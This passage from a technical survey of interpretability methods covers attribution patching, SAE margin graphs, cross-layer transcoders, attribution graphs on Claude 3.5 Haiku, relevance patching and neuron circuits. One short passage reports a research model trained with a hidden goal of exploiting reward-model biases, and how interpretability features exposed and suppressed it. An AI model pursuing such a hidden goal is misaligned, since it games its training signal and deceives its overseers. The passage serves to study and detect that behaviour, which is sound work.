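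Those edges connected whole attention heads, which change much more than a single feature does. The result is therefore a warning about large nodes as well as edges, and does not show that AtP would be equally poor for edges between features. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined the edge method with integrated gradients to find circuits that better preserve the model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang compared the two methods in six settings, and the version with integrated gradients recovered more of the model's performance in all of them. But it was worse in all three Gemma 2 2B settings on a second measure, which penalises any deviation from the full model.

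Edges between features pose an additional problem for gradient estimates, because one feature's effect on another passes through the later SAE's encoder, which switches features on and off, as well as through the real model. A feature's effect on the output passes only through the real model, because the error node keeps every later activation exact.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often setting one active feature to zero changes which features the next layer's SAE selects. The experiments used five public pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Each SAE keeps the 16 or 32 features with the highest encoder scores. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases, and the features that entered or left it made up most of the resulting change in coefficients.

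A gradient estimate can miss a change in which features an SAE keeps. Suppose an SAE keeps the two features with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score from 3.0 to 2.8 and leaves the others alone. The third feature now replaces the second, so the second coefficient falls from 3.0 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. A gradient computed before the intervention predicts only that the second coefficient falls by 0.2. The error in the predicted coefficients is 97% as large as the true change, even though the gradient predicts every score correctly.

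### Selecting the features again

Li's remedy is the margin graph. It uses the same derivatives as an ordinary attribution graph, a map of which active features influence which others, but it keeps the predicted score of every downstream feature, including the inactive ones. If $p$ holds the scores before the intervention and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ their predicted changes, the predicted coefficients are

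$$\hat{f} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p})$$

In the example above, this gives exactly the right answer. It always does if the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention.

On one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, the median error in predicting the effect of setting a feature to zero was 0.739 with the ordinary graph and 0.121 with the margin graph, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. The ordinary graph was much more accurate for weaker interventions. When Li reduced a feature by only 10%, its error was 0.017, compared with 0.010 for the margin graph.

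The error also depends on the activation rule. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, the ordinary graph had an error of only 0.075, because a ReLU coefficient grows smoothly from zero instead of jumping. TopK usually gives a lower reconstruction error at the same L0, so it leaves fewer nodes to test, but it also makes their connections harder to estimate with gradients. JumpReLU coefficients also jump at a threshold, so they may cause a similar problem, though Li did not test them.

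However, better predictions of the coefficients did not give better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M, kept the old reconstruction error, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change at all.

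An SAE can switch features when the underlying activation has barely moved. In the example, the SAE removes 3.0 units of one direction and adds 2.9 of another, even though only one score changed, by 0.2. The reconstruction error also changes and cancels most of this swap. In the TopK pairs, the features that entered or left produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own change in activation. A feature switching off therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped using the information it represented, because the SAE may only have started to describe that information with a different feature.

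This problem gets worse over several layers. When Li predicted the features of a middle SAE and used only those to predict the features of the next SAE, the error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. The error was 0.053 when Li computed the derivative through both layers of the actual model, without rebuilding the activation from features in between. For longer paths, it is better to keep the calculation in the residual stream and use the SAE only at the end.

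Another way to avoid the approximation is to change the graph. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) adds SAEs to GPT-2 Small, along with transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The paths through the MLP layers and through the values that attention moves are then linear, so computing a node's effect along them requires no linear approximation. But these are effects in a model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and transcoders have their own reconstruction errors.

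### Exact recomputation between layers

Exact recomputation was also faster than the margin graph in most of Li's timings. For 48 interventions at one position on an A100, a data centre chip, exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds and the margin graph took 10.3. The margin graph was still slower on the A100 at 768 interventions. On an Apple M4, the margin graph was faster from 192 interventions upward.

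Exact tests take little compute here because each run covers only one layer at one position and gives the change in every downstream feature at once. The number of runs therefore depends on the number of active features, not the number of edges. For a model of Chinchilla's shape on 1,024 tokens, an L0 of 100 gives about 8 million runs, which together take about as much compute as 100 ordinary forward passes. Encoding the results with a dictionary of 131,072 features slightly more than doubles the compute. At the speed assumed earlier, one chip would need about 80 seconds.

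This covers only the effects of features on the next layer's features at the same position, so it leaves out the edges that attention creates between positions. It also doesn't measure how much each edge contributes to the output. But for the edges it covers, a low L0 makes exact testing practical even in a very large model.

The effect of removing many features together is harder to predict. When Li removed all 16 active features at once on the Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the ordinary graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection had an error of at most 0.124, but an exact run measures the effect directly.

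### Learning from a few exact measurements

When there are too many nodes to test, the results of a few exact tests can improve the other estimates. This is the idea behind Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues that shifts all unchecked estimates by the median error of a small sample. The total reduction in error, compared with spending the same number of tests on the largest estimates, is

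$$\text{gain} = H_U - E_U - C$$

Here $H_U$ is the error that the best possible shift would remove, $E_U$ is the loss from estimating that shift with a small sample, and $C$ is the error that the sampled tests would have removed if the experimenter had used them on the largest estimates.

For example, suppose five unchecked estimates have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1. Their absolute values sum to 1.3. Correcting every estimate for the median error, 0.3, reduces that sum to 0.6, so $H_U$ is 0.7. If the sampled tests could have removed 0.5 of error elsewhere, the net gain is 0.2, assuming the sample finds the right median. The method works when most errors have the same sign.

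The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the largest estimates, which they had to check anyway, the results got worse in eight of nine settings. With a representative sample, Guided-AP reduced the error by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B while measuring only 1% of each layer's neurons. Checking only the largest estimates took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same error.

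They have not yet tested Guided-AP on SAE features. Guided-AP would have little to correct where AtP is already accurate, as in GPT-2 Small's middle layers. In early layers, AtP underestimates the size of effects. Because some features raise the metric and others lower it, the errors probably have both signs, so adding the same correction to every estimate would not help. Multiplying the estimates by a factor learned from the sample might work better.

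### Where gradients, exact tests and mixtures work best

On short prompts, it is feasible to patch every feature exactly, which avoids doubt about the accuracy of gradient estimates. Exact patching is also better for measuring the joint effect of a chosen group of features, which takes only one run, and the effect of TopK features on the next layer.

For long prompts or many prompts, gradients are most useful for ranking features by their effect on the output before exact checks. Researchers can also run extra exact tests where AtP is weakest. In a model of Chinchilla's shape with an L0 of 100, testing the first five layers exactly on 1,024 tokens would take about two days on one chip, compared with 34 days for all 80 layers, and AtP could screen the other layers.

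The case for this mixture in frontier models is still an extrapolation. The experiments that compare gradients with exact results on features used models of at most 160 million parameters, although *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies the method of Marks and colleagues to a much larger model. A direct check would be to patch 10,000 active features, chosen at random from every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, on prompts of 20 tokens. This would take one chip about half a minute at the speed assumed earlier. It would show whether AtP is as accurate in this model as in GPT-2 Small, and whether the early layers are still the exception.

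## How behaviour is localised in large models in practice

The most detailed published account of tracing behaviour through a production model concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it. The method uses derivatives, as AtP does, but mainly to measure how features affect each other. It produces an attribution graph, which maps these effects on a single prompt.

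### Features that stand in for the MLP

An SAE feature describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. To trace how one SAE feature affects another across an MLP layer, a researcher has to go through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by using transcoders, whose features take the place of the neurons.

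Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which covers all the MLP layers at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature coefficients computed from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

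Models often repeat or amplify the same information in one layer after another. Separate transcoders need a new feature each time, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use a single feature that writes to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. In the graphs for one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

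### Why the derivatives are exact

If the CLT simply replaced the MLPs, its errors would build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model in three steps:

1. They replace every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction.
2. They add the reconstruction error back as a constant at each layer and position, so the outputs on this prompt match the original model's exactly.
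3. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which a transformer divides each residual vector to control its size) at their values on this prompt.

After this, the path from one feature's output to a later feature's input involves only addition and multiplication by constants. The direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

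where $a_s$ is the coefficient of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the input to $t$ with respect to it. AtP's error comes from curvature, and a linear path has none, so the derivative is correct for a change of any size.

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 1.0 from a "Dallas" feature, −0.6 from another feature and 0.4 from an error node. Its input is 0.8, and with a threshold of 0.5 its coefficient is also 0.8. If we remove "Dallas", the input falls by 1.0 to −0.2, as the edge predicts, but the coefficient falls by only 0.8 because it cannot go below zero. Edges are therefore exact for a feature's input but not for its output, so effects that pass through several features can differ from the sums in the graph. The thresholds cause the same kind of problem that the margin graph addresses for TopK SAEs.

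### What L0 does to the cost of a graph

One backward pass from a feature gives the edges into it from every earlier feature. The number of passes therefore grows linearly with the number of active features, whereas AtP always takes three passes. This gradient method also needs more compute when L0 is higher.

A large number of nodes doesn't by itself require gradients, because exact interventions would need about as many runs as backward passes. In the frozen model, one could change each feature in turn, hold the others fixed, and read off the input to every later feature. The results would be identical because these effects are linear, so the gradient gives the exact change. A backward pass has the advantage of starting from an effect and finding its causes. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore start at the output, compute edges into the most influential features first, and stop when they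 have enough, so they don't need a pass for every active feature in a long prompt.

They rank features by influence through all paths. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges so that those into each node sum to 1. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "Austin", the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" has a strength of 0.3. If the matrix $A$ now holds these scaled edges, the influence through paths of every length is

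$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning a graph by influence typically leaves a tenth of its nodes and a five-hundredth of its edges, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. At the default setting, the graph for one prompt about an acronym had 55 nodes left.

### Sparsity and error in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. The table gives the results for the largest CLT on each.

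| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| L0, all layers together | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised error, average over layers | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same most likely next token after replacing all MLPs | 50% | – |

The larger model has nearly three times as many active features and nearly twice the error, even with a larger dictionary. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models are harder to reconstruct at a given sparsity. But the two L0 values also partly reflect training choices. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because CLTs in that range gave interpretable graphs, and they raised the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs on Haiku because L0 would otherwise have increased.

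An L0 of 235 for a whole model is very low. An SAE with 100 active features at each of 80 layers has 8,000 active features per token, 34 times as many. On a 1,024-token prompt, 235 features per token gives about 240,000 active features. Haiku's size is not public, but if it were as large as Chinchilla, one chip could test them all in a day at the speed assumed earlier, compared with 34 days for the SAE features. A 20-token prompt would have 4,700 active features, which would take about half a minute to test. If they were spread evenly over the layers, there would be more than 5 million possible edges between them, so at this sparsity the main difficulty is the number of connections.

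The saving reduces accuracy. The 50% agreement in the research model was measured on a deliberately difficult test, limited to tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that changes half of these predictions can't stand in for the model. The local version avoids this problem by adding the errors back, but nobody can interpret those errors, and the graph does not trace their causes.

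Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of input to important nodes that comes from features. For one example prompt in the research model, not Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report that the CLT scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. Error nodes therefore supplied about a fifth of the input to important nodes but prevented 39% of the influence on the output from being traced back to the prompt. Separate transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

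The errors can be much worse on unusual text. One request for Haiku to write malware had scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

### Checking the graphs on the real model

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked its main results by intervening on Haiku itself. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", and a direct path that skipped the "Texas" features.

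Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give an answer that was not a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". This swap is the strongest evidence because it produced a specific new answer that the proposed mechanism predicts.

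Each check is an exact intervention on a group of features and takes only a few runs, however many features are active. But these checks are less precise than ordinary patching. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. Such large changes could also affect the model in ways that the features' normal activity does not.

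The intervention method guarantees some agreement with the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at values computed from the graph's features, and let the model recompute only what came later. Direct effects before that layer therefore had to match the graph, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts, removing each feature in the graph one at a time and measuring the change in later features. The rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured changes was 0.72. Kramár and colleagues had hoped sparsity would allow this kind of exhaustive testing, and it was practical here because the CLT was very sparse. The correlation is high enough for the graph to be useful for finding candidates, but individual edges still need to be checked.

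The replacement model matched the original less closely in layers further from an intervention. In the research model, one layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The error grew considerably over later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. They consider the method far from reliable enough to guarantee that a model is safe. When a graph works, an experienced reader can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

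One success involved a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Features linked to these biases were active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried, whatever the topic. Suppressing them reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

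### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention makes the edges exact, but the graph then can't explain why the model attends where it does. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the earlier "B" without showing how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer. Plain AtP does include queries and keys, though it often underestimates their effects.

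The graphs also contain only active features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names can switch them off. Explaining why the model answered therefore requires knowing why the inability features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. Any method that skips inactive features, including exact patching based on a single prompt, misses this part of the explanation.

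A CLT's low L0 can be misleading. Suppose feature A in one layer always activates B in the next, and B then contributes to the output. A CLT can represent this with separate features for A and B, or give A's feature a direct connection that includes B's contribution. Both versions reconstruct the outputs equally well, but the second has one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. L0 values from CLTs and per-layer SAEs are therefore not directly comparable, even at the same error, because some of the CLT's advantage may come from leaving out steps that the model takes.

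### Later use on Claude models

Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses attribution graphs in the model's alignment assessment, along with SAE features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

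The SAE part of that work was limited instead by the number of feature activations. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many about syntax or other matters unrelated to safety. For Opus 4.6, the researchers isolated the relevant groups of features by comparing contrasting prompts, which narrows the list before any causal test and requires neither gradients nor patching.

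Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program experimented with Turn-Averaged SAEs, which average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation. In a 100,000-token transcript with 50 turns, an L0 of 100 at one layer gives 10 million feature activations with an ordinary SAE but only 5,000 with this method, which makes them much easier to read. But the model does not use this average at any one position, so a feature found this way still needs a causal test on individual tokens.

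### Relevance patching

Instead of building better dictionaries, researchers can use the model's own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error. But a model of Chinchilla's shape has 2.7 billion of them on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. Testing them one by one is impractical, so the accuracy of gradient-based estimates of their effects matters a great deal.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, improve the estimate with relevance patching. It has the same form as AtP,

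$$\hat{I}_{RelP} = (a_{noise} - a_{clean})^{\top}\, \rho$$

but $\rho$ comes from a modified backward pass that treats some quantities as constants. Like the attribution graphs, RelP freezes attention weights and normalisation denominators. It also changes two rules inside the MLP.

Many models use the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input $x$ by a gate $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. Attribution patching (AtP) uses the gradient of SiLU to predict a patch's effect, while relevance patching (RelP) holds the gate constant. At $x = -1.28$, SiLU has its minimum of −0.28, so its gradient is zero and AtP predicts no effect for any patch. The gate is 0.22 at that point. If a patch moves $x$ to 0, the true change is 0.28, and RelP predicts 1.28 × 0.22 = 0.28. If the patch moves $x$ to 2, the true change is 2.04 and RelP predicts 0.71, which is far too low but closer than AtP's prediction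 of zero.

The second rule applies where a model multiplies two values, as in the gated MLPs of most recent models. If the values are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total, which counts the output twice. RelP halves each contribution so that they add up to 6.

RelP takes the same three passes as AtP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs like the John and Mary one, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for AtP and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The tests patched whole layer outputs at one position, where AtP is known to be weak, so the results don't imply a similar gain for single SAE features.

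RelP found circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, and it used much less computation. Marks and colleagues had found a large advantage of features over neurons in the same model, and this advantage remained with RelP.

### Small circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford, attributes much of that gap to where the MLP's values were measured. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed all the neurons together. The paper instead uses the values just before that matrix, which made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

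RelP closed the remaining performance gap between neuron circuits and SAE circuits. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the behaviour, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. These results were similar to those from SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes.

A circuit can be small even when most neurons are active. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons per token, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million neuron nodes, of which about 200 matter for the behaviour being studied. Unlike SAE features, neurons are rarely exactly zero, so researchers need more than a check for nonzero activations to find the few that matter.

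Gradients are used here because there are so many nodes. Under the earlier assumptions, testing every neuron exactly on one six-token pair would take 11 minutes on one chip, and the 300 pairs in the training set would take more than two days. RelP needs 900 passes in total, which would take less than a second at the same speed. With a 1,024-token prompt, testing a single pair exactly would take over seven months.

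The Transluce team also repeated the Dallas experiment. They traced 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in six groups that matched those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing a group's strength altered the top answer for five of the six groups, mostly in the expected way. For most of 50 such questions, weakening or strengthening a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Finding the same steps in a different model, with a different kind of node, makes it less likely that they are an artefact of the CLT.

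The team again had to narrow the candidates before scoring edges. It kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 edges per prompt, and scored those edges with RelP. About 100,000 edges were enough to preserve over 80% of the behaviour. This is a small fraction of all possible connections but still far too many to read. The team calls for better ways to group and describe neurons, and reports that its later automated pipeline largely provides them.

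### Pruning weak neuron activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested whether an investigator could ignore weak neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers on each forward pass, the prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

For a model with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, a 2.9% rise would be 0.056. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, that is equivalent to cutting its training compute to about a quarter. The damage is therefore greater than 2.9% may sound, but less than that from the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced only one layer and left the model performing like one trained with 10% of the compute. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ.

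Pruning alone does not make exact testing practical. In a model of Chinchilla's shape, the remaining 7.8% would come to about 2,600 neurons per token in each layer, or 209 million across all layers on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing them all would take one chip more than two years. This is 13 times fewer neurons than before pruning, a smaller reduction than the 20 to 50 times that Kramár and colleagues estimated for SAEs. Skipping the weak neurons would make the test inexact, since changing one could still affect the output. A gradient estimate covers both strong and weak neurons in the same few passes.

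Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons are easier to describe than older work suggested. Most had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, judging by the neurons that drive them and those that use their output. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire strongly in a passage. These predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, which covered only strong activations, activity predicted from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

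Tigges and colleagues use attribution mainly to explain what each neuron does, by tracing its inputs and effects. The pruning test doesn't need gradients because it ranks activations by strength.

Cammarata argues in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. He argues that a neuron's apparently unrelated responses often come from the neuron extending its role step by step. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles", and in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main role.

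Cammarata's estimate contrasts sharply with the median score of 0 out of 14 that Bricken and colleagues reported for neurons in 2023, though both the models and the methods have changed since then. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. The estimate is useful evidence that neurons are worth re-examining, but it is too preliminary to show that superposition is unimportant in language models.

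### The case for learned features

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with neurons, setting neuron activations below a threshold to zero and trying many thresholds. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability. The Transluce team objects that this comparison selects neurons by activation strength rather than by their effect on the output. Its own results suggest that selecting by effect makes a large difference, so a fair test would trace neurons and transcoder features with gradients in the same model. Ameisen and colleagues also expect graphs of raw neurons to give many interesting insights.

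The stronger argument for features is that there are fewer of them to test. On a 20-token prompt, a CLT with Haiku's L0 leaves 4,700 active features, and researchers can test every one in the real model. A model of Chinchilla's shape has 52 million neuron nodes on the same prompt. Researchers who work with neurons therefore have to trust a gradient ranking or check it with random subsets, as Kramár and colleagues do.

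Pruning tests are also weak evidence about rare behaviours. If removing weak activations raises the loss by 5 on one token in a thousand, the average loss rises by only 0.005. Pruning could therefore remove a concept spread thinly across many neurons with little effect on the result. An SAE can lose rare concepts in the same way, so it is worth testing the behaviour in question, whichever nodes one uses.

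Neurons require no extra training, so they are available immediately, even at intermediate points in a model's own training. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has to be trained separately for each model, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. But neurons exist only inside MLP layers. The residual stream and the outputs of attention heads have no comparable set of natural units, and in Llama 3.1 8B even circuits built from MLP outputs, which mix the neurons' activations, were 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. Researchers still need learned features, or much coarser nodes such as whole attention heads, to follow information through those parts of a model.
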